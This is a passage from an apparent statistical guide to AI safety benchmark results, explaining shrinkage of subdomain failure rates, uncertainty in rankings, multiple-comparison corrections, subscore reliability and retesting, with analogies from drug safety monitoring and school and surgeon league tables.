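One reply is that the evaluator pooled the wrong subdomains and should have used a multilevel model that groups subdomains into domains. This works when weaknesses cluster within domains.

Pooling within a domain can hide a weak subdomain even more if the others in that domain are safe. Suppose A shared a domain with B, D and H, the three subdomains with no failures in the invented test. The domain would have 3 failures in 50 items, or 6%. Pulling A toward 6% with the same prior strength would give an estimate of 14.7%, lower than the 17.3% from pooling over the whole test. Related harms can also have different failure rates. A developer may have trained a model thoroughly against one kind of fraud and overlooked another.

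### Allowing for exceptions in the prior

Another reply is to change the prior so that it expects occasional extremes. A mixture prior does this by assuming two kinds of subdomain. For example, each subdomain might have a 95% chance of coming from the fitted Beta distribution and a 5% chance of being an exception, for which any failure rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. The results then update those chances:

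P(exception | k failures) = 0.05 × P(k | exception) / [0.05 × P(k | exception) + 0.95 × P(k | ordinary)]

With ten items, an exception has a 9.1% chance of producing any particular number of failures. An ordinary subdomain has a 7.0% chance of producing exactly three, so A's three failures hardly distinguish between the two, and A's chance of being an exception rises only from 5% to 6%. An ordinary subdomain would produce seven failures only 0.06% of the time. If A had seven failures, its chance of being an exception would rise to 89%, and its estimate would move most of the way back to the raw rate.

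A heavy-tailed prior, such as a t distribution for the log-odds, has a similar effect without dividing subdomains into two kinds. Both approaches keep pooling from hiding unmistakably bad results. They help much less with a subdomain whose true failure rate is 40%, which will typically fail about four items in ten. For that result, the mixture prior gives an estimate of 24%, compared with 21% from ordinary pooling. The 5% is also a judgment, since twelve subdomains are too few to estimate how common exceptions are.

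### Limiting how far an estimate can move

Efron and Morris's limit on shrinkage avoids the need to model exceptions. The evaluator calculates the pooled estimate but keeps it within a fixed distance of the raw rate. One standard error is a natural choice. For ten items and a failure rate of 10%, that is 9.5 percentage points, so A's estimate stops at 20.5% instead of falling to 17.3%, and F's stops at 18.3% instead of 18.0%. J's limit of 17.8% has no effect because pooling lowers its estimate only to 18.7%.

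The next table compares the methods for three possible results in a subdomain with ten items. The other settings are the same as in the invented data.

| Failures / items (invented) | Raw rate | Ordinary pooling | Mixture prior | One-standard-error limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/10 | 30% | 17.3% | 18.3% | 20.5% |
| 5/10 | 50% | 24.5% | 33.5% | 40.5% |
| 7/10 | 70% | 31.8% | 62.8% | 60.5% |

Unlike the mixture prior, the limit guarantees that the estimate for a ten-item subdomain will be too low by at most 9.5 points on average, however extreme the subdomain is. Ordinary pooling would understate a true rate of 40% by 19 points. But the limit also restricts the correction of results that are extreme only by chance, so it reduces total error less than ordinary pooling does.

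The limit depends on which failure rate the evaluator uses to compute the standard error. The 9.5 points come from the test-wide rate of 10%. With A's own raw rate of 30%, the standard error would be 14.5 points, and A's estimate could fall as low as 15.5%. The pooled estimate of 17.3% is above that, so the limit would not change it. An evaluator should therefore fix the limit in advance, and could apply it only to downward moves if understating danger is the main concern.

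### Checking one area at a time

Statisticians at Statistics Canada have developed checks for whether to trust a particular area's pooled estimate. *Two local diagnostics to evaluate the efficiency of the empirical best predictor* calculates a break-even point like the 32% above, which is how unusual an area can be before its raw estimate becomes more accurate than the pooled one. It then assesses whether the area could plausibly be that unusual.

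This is the right question to ask about A, but ten items are too few to answer it. A's Wilson interval runs from 11% to 60%, so its true rate could easily be above or below 32%.

*Two local diagnostics to evaluate the efficiency of the empirical best predictor* includes an equally hard case in its simulation of unemployment rates in 140 cities. Four of the cities have an extreme local effect of five times the model's standard deviation, or about 4.4 percentage points, and their samples contain 10, 100, 501 and 3,773 people. If a tenth of the people are unemployed, the standard error in the largest sample is about half a point, so the effect should be obvious there. In the sample of ten, the standard error is 9.5 points, more than twice the effect. This kind of diagnostic is most useful for medium-sized subdomains, where there is enough data to show that the model is wrong but pooling still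 changes the estimate.

### Separating the estimate from the decision

A pooled estimate alone is a poor basis for a safety decision because it is the middle of a range of plausible failure rates, and comparing it with a threshold ignores the rest of that range. The evaluator can instead calculate the probability that the subdomain's true failure rate is above the threshold.

Suppose the developer considers any true failure rate above 15% unacceptable. Under the beta-binomial model, A's updated distribution is Beta(4.75, 22.75). The probability that the true rate exceeds 15% is 0.58 for A, 0.66 for F and 0.75 for J.

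How high the probability must be before the evaluator acts depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Missing a dangerous subdomain could expose users to harm, while a false alarm may cost only some extra testing. If P is the probability that the rate is above the threshold, flagging the subdomain has the lower expected cost when

P × cost of a miss > (1 − P) × cost of a false alarm

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, this means flagging any subdomain with P above 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. A, F and J are well above that. The next highest are C at 0.17 and G at 0.15. B and D, with no failures in ten, are at about 0.05. If a miss were nine times as bad, the cut-off would be 0.1 and the evaluator would flag C and G as well.

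The evaluator would make the same decision with a 20% threshold, even though none of the pooled estimates exceeds it. A, F and J each have a probability between 0.3 and 0.4 of a true failure rate above 20%, so if missing a dangerous subdomain is four times as bad as a false alarm, the evaluator would flag all three. Pooling hid them only because the developer compared the estimates with a threshold and ignored their uncertainty.

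In a ten-item subdomain, P for the 15% threshold exceeds 0.2 once there are two failures. The table compares flagging the subdomain at that point with flagging it when the pooled estimate exceeds 20%, which takes four failures.

| Rule for ten items | Flags a true rate of 40% | Flags a true rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled estimate above 20% | 62% of the time | 1% of the time |
| Probability above 0.2 that the rate exceeds 15% | 95% of the time | 26% of the time |

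The second rule finds nearly all such dangerous subdomains but also flags about a quarter of ordinary ones. That many false flags is acceptable if a flag leads to more testing, but much less acceptable if it blocks a release.

These probabilities depend on the amount of pooling. With an average of 10%, A's probability of exceeding 15% falls below 0.2 once M is above about 80, and J's once M is above about 130. The rough range for M in the invented data was 3 to 240, so very strong pooling could still hide all three. A full Bayesian model averages over the uncertainty in M. Someone using the simpler formula should repeat the calculation for several values of M and treat a subdomain as flagged if it is flagged at any reasonable value.

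### A precedent in drug safety

Drug regulators have used shrinkage to look for rare dangers since long before AI safety tests existed. They collect reports of health problems that follow the use of a drug or vaccine, and look for combinations that occur more often than expected. The expected count comes from the table of reports itself:

expected = reports about the product × reports of the problem / all reports

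Most combinations have very few reports. If a drug has one report of a problem and an expected count of 0.01, the ratio is 100, but one report is weak evidence. In 1999, the statistician William DuMouchel, working with a US Food and Drug Administration database, proposed shrinking these ratios toward values typical of the whole table. A simplified version adds the same constant to the observed and expected counts. With a constant of 2, the ratio of 100 becomes 3/2.01, or about 1.5, while a ratio of 5 based on 100 reports and an expected 20 becomes 102/22, or about 4.6. DuMouchel's own version uses a mixture prior, which makes some allowance for exceptional combinations.

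The method became controversial in September 2026, when *The BMJ* published an investigation of covid vaccine monitoring by the journalist David Willman. According to StudyFinds' *FDA Warned COVID Vaccine Safety Tool Was Broken* (2026), the FDA used a shrinkage method, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was supposed to compare simple proportions of reports. The CDC did not run its comparison for safety signals until 2022. Over 13 weeks that year, the comparison flagged heart inflammation, facial paralysis and ringing in the ears every time, while the FDA's method flagged none of them. Willman reports that Ana Szarfman, an FDA medical officer, had warned colleagues by early 2021 that the FDA's method could miss signals, and that superiors told Szarfman to stop sending analyses.

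Besides shrinkage, part of the problem was what statisticians call masking. Fung (2026), in *When statistical models fail*, explains that over 90% of reports during the pandemic involved covid vaccines, so the vaccines' own reports raised the expected count they were compared against. In an invented table of 1,000 reports, 900 concern covid vaccines and 20 mention heart inflammation, 19 of them about the vaccines. The expected count of vaccine reports mentioning heart inflammation is 900 × 20 / 1,000 = 18, so the ratio of actual to expected reports is 19/18, or 1.06. Even if all 20 reports concerned the vaccines, the ratio would be only 1.11. A comparison like the CDC's divides the share of vaccine reports that mention heart inflammation (19/900) by the share among other reports (1/100), which gives 2.1.

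Neither calculation in this example uses shrinkage, which would have pulled the 1.06 even closer to 1. Fung also criticises the simple comparison, because testing so many combinations can raise false alarms and because masking can also affect it if analysts compare one covid vaccine with a group of reports dominated by another.

Critics of the investigation dispute what the missing signals meant. In Tribe's *Possible flaws found in early US COVID vaccine safety monitoring* (2026), the vaccinologist Helen Petousis-Harris says the findings raise legitimate concerns, but points out that other analyses identified heart inflammation during 2021 and that researchers later established it as a rare side effect of mRNA vaccines. A signal is a reason to investigate, and doesn't show that a vaccine caused the problem. *The BMJ Is Once Again Providing Fuel for Anti-Vaccine Influencers* (vaxopedia.org,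 2026) argues that many of the additional signals, including the one for facial paralysis, do not correspond to real harms, and attributes the timing of the US heart inflammation signal to the later vaccination of young people. A Senate subcommittee report, described in Lucas's *Senate Report* (2026), accuses officials of ignoring dozens of signals from Szarfman's alternative method. Republican senator Ron Johnson chairs the subcommittee, and the report criticises the previous, Democratic administration.

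The dispute over individual signals doesn't affect the statistical lesson about masking. An AI evaluator who flagged only subdomains far above the test's own average could make the same mistake, because a model that failed 40% of items in every subdomain would have no outliers. Flagging every subdomain above a fixed failure rate, such as 15%, avoids this. The plan to use two methods was also sensible, since each could have exposed the other's errors, but it required both agencies to run their analyses from the start. In a safety test, the raw counts are already available, so a large gap between a subdomain's raw rate and its pooled estimate is easy to see. Such a gap is a good reason to write more items for that subdomain.

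## How uncertain a ranking of subdomains is

In the invented data, subdomain A ranks worst by raw rate and J ranks worst by pooled estimate. The two methods disagree because there are too few items to establish which subdomain is worst. A numbered list hides this uncertainty more than most other ways of presenting the results.

### Small subdomains fill both ends

If all twelve true failure rates were 10%, any ranking would be due to chance. The table shows how often each group of four subdomains would still produce an extreme result.

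| Items per subdomain | At least one of four has a raw rate of 30% or more | At least one of four has no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 82% |
| 20 | 4% | 40% |
| 40 | 0.2% | 6% |

The ten-item subdomains would usually take the bottom places and often the top one as well. *The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) gives several cases where people mistook this effect of small samples for a discovery. The US counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer are mostly rural, and so are those with the highest, so the low rates are not evidence that country life is healthy. A county of 100 people falls in the lowest group if nobody dies of the disease and in the highest if one person does.

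The same mistake helped to shape education policy. Advocates of small schools had pointed out that many of the best schools were small, and the Gates Foundation and others funded programmes to split up large schools. Wainer and a colleague looked at fifth-grade scores in 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. Six of the 50 best schools were among the 50 smallest, four times as many as expected if size didn't matter, but so were nine of the 50 worst. Across all the schools, size had almost no relation to scores.

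### Shrinkage reverses the problem

Pooling pulls the estimates for small subdomains toward the average. This keeps small subdomains from dominating the extremes of a ranking, but it overcorrects, so large subdomains dominate instead. Gelman and Price (1999) demonstrated this in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading* by simulating cancer rates in US counties, with true rates unrelated to population. The average county had 80,000 people. The expected average population was 16,000 among the tenth of counties with the highest raw rates and 190,000 among the tenth with the highest pooled estimates.

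The Beta distribution fitted to the invented data gives a similar result. If every subdomain's true rate came from that distribution, about 11% of ten-item subdomains would have a raw rate of 30% or more, compared with 3% of forty-item ones. Pooled estimates above 18% would occur in 4% of ten-item subdomains and 10% of forty-item ones. The number of items therefore partly explains why A, with ten, tops the raw ranking and J, with forty, tops the pooled one.

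Gelman and Price found that ranking by statistical significance, or by the probability of exceeding a threshold, generally has the same defect. For exploring data, they suggest drawing many complete sets of plausible true rates from the model and looking at the top of each set. If the model is right, a subdomain's chance of appearing at the top doesn't depend on its number of items. They admit that several conflicting maps would confuse most readers, and several conflicting rankings probably would too.

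### Rates, ranks and spread need different estimates

A pooled estimate is the best guess at a subdomain's failure rate if the aim is a small squared error, but it is not designed for other aims, such as ranking subdomains. Richardson notes in *Interpreting Posterior Relative Risk Estimates in Disease-Mapping Studies* that estimating the ranks of areas, or the overall distribution of their disease risks, calls for different criteria.

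In the invented data, the raw rates have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, because sampling error adds to the real differences. The pooled estimates have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the model's estimate for the true rates is 7 points. A count of pooled estimates above 20% would be zero, which would understate how many true rates are that high. An evaluator could show a realistic spread by stretching the pooled estimates away from 10% by a factor of 7/5, which moves J from 18.7% to about 22%, but this makes each estimate less accurate on average.

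For ranks, the natural estimate is the expected rank, which averages a subdomain's position over all the plausible sets of true rates:

expected rank of A = 1 + sum of P(other subdomain is worse than A)

where the sum covers the other eleven subdomains and rank 1 is the worst. The table uses the beta-binomial model with an average of 10% and M fixed at 17.5.

| Subdomain (invented data) | Pooled rate | Stretched rate | Expected rank | Chance of being worst | 95% rank interval |
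|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 18.7% | 22% | 2.3 | 32% | 1 to 6 |
| F | 18.0% | 21% | 2.7 | 29% | 1 to 7 |
| A | 17.3% | 20% | 3.1 | 27% | 1 to about 9 |
| B | 6.4% | 5% | 8.5 | 1% | 2 to 12 |

B passed all ten of its items, yet its expected rank is only 8.5 out of 12. A subdomain with no items would have an expected rank of 6.5, the middle of the list, so the ten passes moved B two places.

### Probabilities of order

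The simplest way to express uncertainty about a ranking is to give the probability that one subdomain is worse than another. The evaluator draws a plausible true failure rate for each subdomain from that subdomain's updated Beta distribution, repeats this thousands of times, and counts how often the first rate is higher. The probability that J is worse than A is only about 0.58, and the probability that J is worse than F is about 0.54, so the order of the top three is little better than chance. The probability that J is worse than subdomain I, which had 3 failures in 40, is about 0.95.

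J is the most likely of the twelve subdomains to be the worst, but a developer who fixed only J would have about a two in three chance of missing the worst one. There is an 88% chance that the worst is A, F or J. Knowing this is much more useful than the ranking, although it doesn't identify which of the three is the worst.

These probabilities treat M as known. Allowing for its uncertainty would make the rank intervals somewhat wider.

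### Confidence sets for ranks

The rank intervals above assume that the beta-binomial model is right. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) gives intervals that need no assumption about how the true values are distributed. The method starts from the differences between places, because a place's rank depends only on how many others are above and below it.

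Their example ranks five US areas by how well children from poor families do as adults. Trenton ranks third, with a score of 0.433.

1. Calculate the difference between Trenton and each of the other four areas, with intervals wide enough that all four are right at once in 95% of samples.
2. Count the areas that are clearly better. Only Linton, at 0.608, qualifies.
3. Count the areas that are clearly worse. Only Albany, at 0.331, qualifies.
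4. Trenton's rank must then lie between 2 and 4.

This is a marginal confidence set, so the 95% applies to Trenton alone. A reader interested in the whole ranking needs simultaneous sets, which contain all the true ranks at once in 95% of samples. These require the intervals in step 1 to cover every pair of areas. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) shows that Tukey's method, a standard procedure for comparing all pairs of averages, also provides simultaneous sets for ranks. A third kind of set lists every area that could be among the best or worst few.

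*csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) provides software for all three and applies it to the 2018 PISA maths tests of 15-year-olds in 37 countries. The United Kingdom came 13th, but its marginal set runs from 7th to 23rd. Twelve countries could have been in the top five. PISA tests thousands of students in a typical country, so a ranking based on ten prompts per subdomain is unlikely to be more certain.

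Mogstad and colleagues show that the bootstrap, a simpler method that resamples the results and records how the ranks change, can fail when true values are close together, because it treats chance gaps in the sample as real. The milder subdomains of a safety test can be expected to have close true values. When true values are exactly tied, an evaluator also has to decide how to define rank. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) gives tied institutions a set of ranks, since a tiny change in performance could put them in any order. If all twelve subdomains had the same true rate, each would have every rank from 1 to 12.

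### Correcting for 66 comparisons

The standard version of the method uses normal approximations, which work badly for subdomains with few or no failures. The same counting works with any valid test of the differences, such as Fisher's exact test, which compares two sets of pass/fail counts directly and suits ten-item subdomains.

Twelve subdomains form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. In the invented data, Fisher's test gives a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this extreme if the two true rates were equal) below 0.05 for nine of them, namely each of A, F and J against each of H, K and L. This is weaker evidence of a division into dangerous and safe subdomains than it seems, because a 5% threshold allows up to about three false differences among 66 pairs on average, and searching all the pairs for the largest gaps tends to pick out these false differences.

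The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, here 0.05/66 = 0.00076. This keeps the chance of even one false difference below 5%. Holm's method, which is slightly less strict, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/66, the next with 0.05/65, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The smallest p-value in the invented data is 0.023, for J against H, so neither method finds any difference. J would have needed 15 failures in 40, instead of nine, to differ significantly from K, which had two.

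The simultaneous confidence set for every subdomain's rank is therefore 1 to 12, so no position in the ranking is secure by this standard. Even an evaluator interested only in J, with eleven comparisons and a threshold of 0.0045, would get the same set. The twelve true rates may still differ, and a single test of all twelve can detect variation that the pairwise comparisons miss.

The problem gets worse when a benchmark has more categories. The 44 categories of SORRY-Bench form 946 pairs, so uncorrected tests could produce as many as 47 false differences on average. Similarly, Mogstad and colleagues found narrow confidence sets for the 50 most populous US commuting zones, but much less informative ones when they included all the zones or divided the country into counties and smaller districts.

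The strict correction suits a published ranking better than a private decision about where to test next. For that decision, J's range of 1 to 6 under the beta-binomial model is a reasonable guide if the model is roughly right. Without the model, J's range is 1 to 12.

### Overlapping intervals are a poor test

Readers often judge a difference by checking whether two error bars overlap. If two 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is usually real, but overlap doesn't show that there is no difference. Suppose two independent estimates have the same standard error, s. Their intervals stop overlapping when the estimates are 2 × 1.96s = 3.92s apart. The standard error of the difference is √2 × s, so a gap of 1.96 × √2 × s = 2.77s is enough for significance at the 5% level. Requiring that the intervals don't overlap is equivalent to testing at about the 0.6% level.

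For example, the Wilson intervals for J and K in the invented data overlap (12.3% to 37.5% for J and 1.4% to 16.5% for K), yet Fisher's test on this pair alone gives a p-value of 0.048.

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League Tables and Their Limitations*, use intervals designed so that readers can compare two institutions by checking whether their intervals overlap. With equal standard errors, each interval extends about 1.39 standard errors either side of the estimate, so two intervals just touch when the difference reaches the 5% significance level. The intervals are meant for someone comparing one pair, such as a parent choosing between two local schools, and don't correct for searching through the whole list. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter also object to checking each interval against the overall average, because two institutions whose intervals both include the average can still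 differ clearly from each other.

### What happened with schools and surgeons

British governments began publishing rankings of schools and hospitals in the 1990s, and Goldstein and Spiegelhalter examined how much of the order reflected real differences. One of their data sets covered the final exams of 21,654 students at 325 schools and colleges, an average of 67 students each. They adjusted for the students' earlier exam results and drew intervals for 75 randomly chosen institutions. The intervals did not separate about two-thirds of all possible pairs.

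They also ranked 15 Scottish health boards by teenage conception rates. A multilevel model made the estimated rates more accurate but the ranks even more uncertain. Both effects follow from the formula for shrinkage. For equal samples, pooling multiplies the gap between two estimates by w, the weight on the raw rate, but multiplies their standard errors by √w, which is larger than w because w is below 1. The gap therefore shrinks relative to the uncertainty. For a ten-item subdomain in the invented data, w is 0.36, so the ratio of gap to uncertainty falls by 40%.

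In New York, newspapers obtained patient death rates for named heart surgeons. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter took 17 of the 87 surgeons in one published table and found that they could confidently place only five in the upper or lower half, or two after pooling. Other researchers had noticed that 46% of surgeons changed halves within a year, and blamed the way the rates were adjusted for how ill the patients were. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter reply that such movement is inevitable when surgeons of broadly similar skill are ranked. The subdomains of a safety test will change places in the same way. If a developer retrains a model to fix the worst-ranked subdomain, that subdomain will probably look better on fresh items even if the training did nothing, because its first result was probably unlucky.

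Goldstein and Spiegelhalter accept rankings as a way to pick out extreme institutions for further study, but not as final judgments. Public Finance reports that Goldstein and George Leckie later called for school league tables to be scrapped, having found very few schools that clearly differed from the average.

### Rankings of AI models

Most published AI rankings order models rather than subdomains, but they face the same problem. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested 39 language models on tasks for the German public sector and calculated a 95% interval for every score. The table shows how many models' intervals overlapped the leader's, and how many of the 38 pairs of adjacent models had intervals that did not overlap.

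| Task | Models in the top group, including the leader | Neighbouring pairs with separate intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 1 | 7 of 38 |
| Answering questions | 16 | 2 of 38 |
| Extracting topics | 7 | 1 of 38 |
| All three combined | 10 | 6 of 38 |

So a buyer who chose the top model for answering questions would have no good statistical reason to prefer it to fifteen others. Dalerci and colleagues recommend reading the results for questions and topics as broad tiers. Their top groups may be somewhat too large, because they use the overlap test. All the models answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question would cancel much of the noise. Giving larger datasets more weight would also cut the top group for questions from 16 models to 4, but Dalerci and colleagues kept equal weights so that their own, smaller German datasets would still count. The intervals don't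 cover changes in rank that a different AI judge could cause.

*Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2026) ranks models separately within narrow categories, using very few human grades. One of its benchmarks, BigGen Bench, has 695 prompts in 77 tasks, or about nine per task. The paper's method, tensor factorization, describes every model, prompt and judge by ten numbers each, and predicts a grade from how well the three sets match. It first learns the numbers for models and prompts from many AI judges' scores. It then uses the human grades only to learn the ten numbers that describe a human judge and the cut-offs between grades.

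Using 10% of the human grades, fewer than one for every two prompts, was enough to reliably separate some of the four models within single categories. On Gecko, a benchmark for image generators, Google's Imagen matched its rival SDXL on one category of prompts and did significantly worse on another. The 95% intervals are simultaneous across the models and categories shown. Their width is set by simulating the errors of all the estimates together, recording the largest error in each simulation, and choosing a multiplier that covers it 95% of the time.

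This precision comes from the AI judges, and the intervals treat everything learned from them as exact. Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals can be too narrow when the judges' scores are scarce. For safety tests, a blind spot shared by the judges seems the greater danger. If every judge overlooked one kind of harm, a few human grades could not correct the numbers for those prompts, because the method fixes those numbers before using any human grades. An optional last step adjusts them, but it invalidates the intervals. The method can rank models within a category, but it can't show whether a model is worse at fraud than at malware, because the scale differs from category to category.

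### Tiers and grades

Tiers imply less unsupported precision than ranks, but grouping subdomains that the data can't separate doesn't always produce clear tiers. In uncorrected tests, J differs significantly from K, but C, with one failure in ten, doesn't differ significantly from either, so it could join either tier. Small subdomains will often be hard to place in this way, because results from a few items are consistent with a wide range of failure rates.

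Grades based on a fixed standard avoid this, because each subdomain's grade depends only on its own probability of being unacceptable. With the 15% threshold used earlier, an evaluator could give a high grade of concern to subdomains whose failure rate has a probability above 0.2 of exceeding the threshold, medium to those between 0.1 and 0.2, and low to the rest. A, F and J would be high, C and G medium, and the other seven low. Subdomains within a grade are not ranked, so the evaluator doesn't have to justify putting J above A.

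One more failure can change a small subdomain's grade. B and D get a low grade mainly because the model did well in other subdomains, since ten passes alone can't rule out a failure rate of 25%. Evaluators who publish grades should therefore print the number of items beside each one, and could mark any grade that one more failure would change.

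## Telling a real weakness from a chance result

Subdomains A, F and J are all graded high concern in the invented data, but the model may not actually be worse at them. An evaluator can check this by first doing calculations on the existing results, then writing new items only if a weakness still looks plausible.

### An overall test for differences

Raw rates would vary even if all twelve true rates were equal. A heterogeneity test checks whether the raw rates vary more than chance would explain. Factories use the same test to compare the share of defective products from several suppliers or production runs, as in NIST's *Do all the processes have the same proportion of defectives?* The test statistic is X², which also went into the estimate of M. In the invented data, X² is 23.9 with 11 degrees of freedom, and the chi-squared distribution gives a p-value of about 0.013.

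That distribution is an approximation that works well when every expected count is at least 5, according to the University of Vermont's *Alternative Tests for Contingency Tables*. Here, the expected number of failures is only 1, 2 or 4, depending on the subdomain's size. The CBU statistics Wiki's *Rationale behind using Monte-Carlo simulations to obtain exact p-values* describes the usual remedy of simulating the statistic thousands of times. For the invented test, a computer would randomly assign the 28 failures among the 280 items, recalculate X², and repeat this 5,000 times. The p-value is the share of repeats in which X² is at least 23.9. With failures assigned this way, X² has a variance of about 21.5, against 22 for the chi-squared distribution, so the simulated p-value will probably fall between 0.01 and 0.02.

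The true rates therefore probably differ, but the test doesn't show which subdomains are responsible. Fisher's exact test, comparing each subdomain with the other eleven combined, gives one-sided p-values of 0.009 for J, 0.037 for F and 0.067 for A. None of these is below the Bonferroni threshold for twelve comparisons, which is 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. The overall test can be significant when none of the separate tests is, because it combines moderate evidence from several subdomains.

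A high p-value would not show that the subdomains are equally safe. With ten subdomains of ten items each, and true failure rates as spread out as the invented data suggest, the heterogeneity test would detect the differences only about a quarter of the time.

### Reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation among observed scores that reflects true differences. In the beta-binomial model, it equals the weight on the raw rate, items / (items + M). With M at 17.5, reliability is 0.36 for ten items and 0.70 for forty. If an evaluator gave the model two separate sets of ten items per subdomain, the two sets of raw rates would correlate at only about 0.36. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes 4 × M items per subdomain, or about 70. This figure is very uncertain because the rough range for M was 3 to 240, which gives a range of 12 to 960 items.

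The number of items needed also depends on how narrow the subject is. Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, cite a personality questionnaire whose 30 scales have only eight items each but an average reliability of 0.75. They point out that such scales measure narrow traits, while a school subject such as mathematics covers many separate skills. Fraud may be closer to mathematics, since it ranges from forged passports to false insurance claims.

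### Whether a subscore beats the total

A subscore can be fairly reliable and still add nothing to the overall score. Haberman (2005), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed judging subscores by how accurately they estimate their own true values. Suppose many people take an exam with a maths section. There are two simple ways to estimate one person's true maths score:

- Start at the average maths score and move toward the person's own maths score, by a fraction equal to that section's reliability.
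- Start at the average maths score and move up or down according to the person's total score on the whole exam.

The maths score has added value only if the first estimate has the lower mean squared error.

Sinharay and colleagues apply this to an exam for prospective primary teachers with four sections of 30 questions. One candidate scored 12 in maths, where the average was 19.4, but had a nearly average total. The candidate's true maths score is estimated at 13.1 from the maths score and 18.3 from the total. Across all candidates, using the maths score removed 85% of the squared error of giving everyone the average, compared with 76% for the total, so the maths score was worth reporting. In the other three sections, the total was the better guide, even with 30 questions in each.

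Sinharay and colleagues describe a survey of 25 exams in which 16 had no subscore with added value. Simulations suggested that, to add value, a subscore needs roughly 20 items and a true correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85. Sampling error weakens observed correlations, so an analyst estimates the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two subscores' reliabilities.

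Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, fitted a formula to simulated exams:

value-added ratio = 1.15 + 0.51 × reliability − 0.67 × true correlation with the rest of the test

A subscore is worth reporting if the ratio is above 1. A subscore with a reliability of 0.36 passes only if its true correlation with the rest of the test is below 0.5, while one with a reliability of 0.70 passes at correlations up to about 0.75.

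To use these methods on a safety test, an evaluator needs results from many AI models, which take the place of the exam candidates. Reliability then describes differences between models within one subdomain, so it may not match the figures calculated from one model's twelve subdomains. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, estimated the correlations needed for such a check using results from 81 models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests in seven categories of 22 to 100 items. Outside copyright, the true correlations between categories were mostly between 0.65 and 0.85, high enough that a ten-item score would probably add little information beyond the total score. Copyright had lower correlations with the other categories, between 0.34 and 0.64. Stewart and colleagues suggest this is because reproducing protected text depends largely on what a model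 memorised in training.

Benchmark designers usually report subscores despite such doubts. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, recorded subscores for 363 of 454 entries.

A low value-added ratio means that, across models, the total score usually predicts a subdomain better than the subdomain's own few items do. The method is based on average error, so it can mislead when one model is exceptional, as shrinkage can, and a low ratio is therefore not a reason to ignore a dangerous result.

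### Retesting on fresh items

The most convincing check is to write new items for the suspected subdomain and test the model again. The new failure rate will usually be lower, because the bad luck that helped make the subdomain stand out doesn't carry over to new items. This effect is called regression to the mean.

Sinharay and colleagues showed this effect by splitting the teachers' exam into three short forms of similar difficulty, each with ten maths and ten science questions. On the first form, 6,035 candidates scored in roughly the bottom quarter for science. Of these, 34% scored above that cut-off on the second form and 49% did on the third. Another 373 candidates looked weak in maths and strong in science on the first form, but only about half of them scored higher in science than in maths on each of the other forms.

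For subdomain A in the invented data, the best guess for the failure rate on new items is the shrunken estimate of 17.3%, not the raw 30%. Even without retraining, the model should fail about seven of 40 new items, rather than the twelve implied by the raw rate. If a developer has retrained the model, running the old version on the same new items would show how much of any improvement came from the retraining.

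The evaluator should decide before the retest how many failures will count as confirmation. The table shows the chance of confirming a weakness in A under two possible rules.

| Rule for 40 new items | True rate of 10% | True rate of 17.3% | True rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 9 failures | 1.5% | 25% | 89% |
| At least 7 failures | 10% | 55% | 98% |

The stricter rule gives few false alarms and usually detects a failure rate as high as A's raw rate. But if the true rate is 17.3%, a retest will miss the weakness three times out of four. Fewer than nine failures is therefore good evidence against a rate of 30% but weak evidence against a moderate one. The looser rule is better if missing a weakness is a more serious mistake than a false alarm.

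These error rates apply only to the new items. Adding the original 3/10 to the count would bring back the bad luck that may have drawn attention to A. A retest also needs less correction for multiple comparisons, because it covers only the subdomains chosen beforehand. If the evaluator retested A, F and J under the stricter rule and all three had true rates of 10%, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 4.6%.

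Unlike the test, the final estimate can include all 50 items, because shrinkage already allows for luck in the first ten. Nine failures in the retest would give A an estimate of (12 + 1.75)/(50 + 17.5) = 20.4%, and four would give 13.0%.

An evaluator with a large item bank can hold some items back instead of writing new ones. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automatically sorts a benchmark's questions into a tree of increasingly specific skills, then flags skills on which a model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. The method doesn't correct for testing many skills, so some flags will be false. However, the researchers check the flagged skills on a separate test set, where chance results from the first set don't carry over.

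### Weak compared with what?

A confirmed failure rate of 30% could mean that the model is unusually unsafe or that the items are unusually hard. Comparing other models' results on the same items can help distinguish the two.

For *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote a policy for each of ten areas of safety and generated 25 prompts per policy. Removing the prompts that the AI judge had graded inconsistently left 226. In tests run in May and June 2025, models gave safe responses to an average of 95.7% of the misinformation prompts, but only 24.3% of those about privacy and impersonation. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the highest overall score. Privacy was its weakest area, at 45.5%, but Haiku was still unusually good in that area compared with other models, none of which scored higher.

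When every model does badly, comparing them can't show whether they share a weakness or the standard is unusually strict. For example, Contreras's policy banned writing anything falsely attributed to a real person, but Contreras notes that developers may regard imitating public figures as creative or satirical. Someone who agrees with the policy should still count violations as failures, however common they are.

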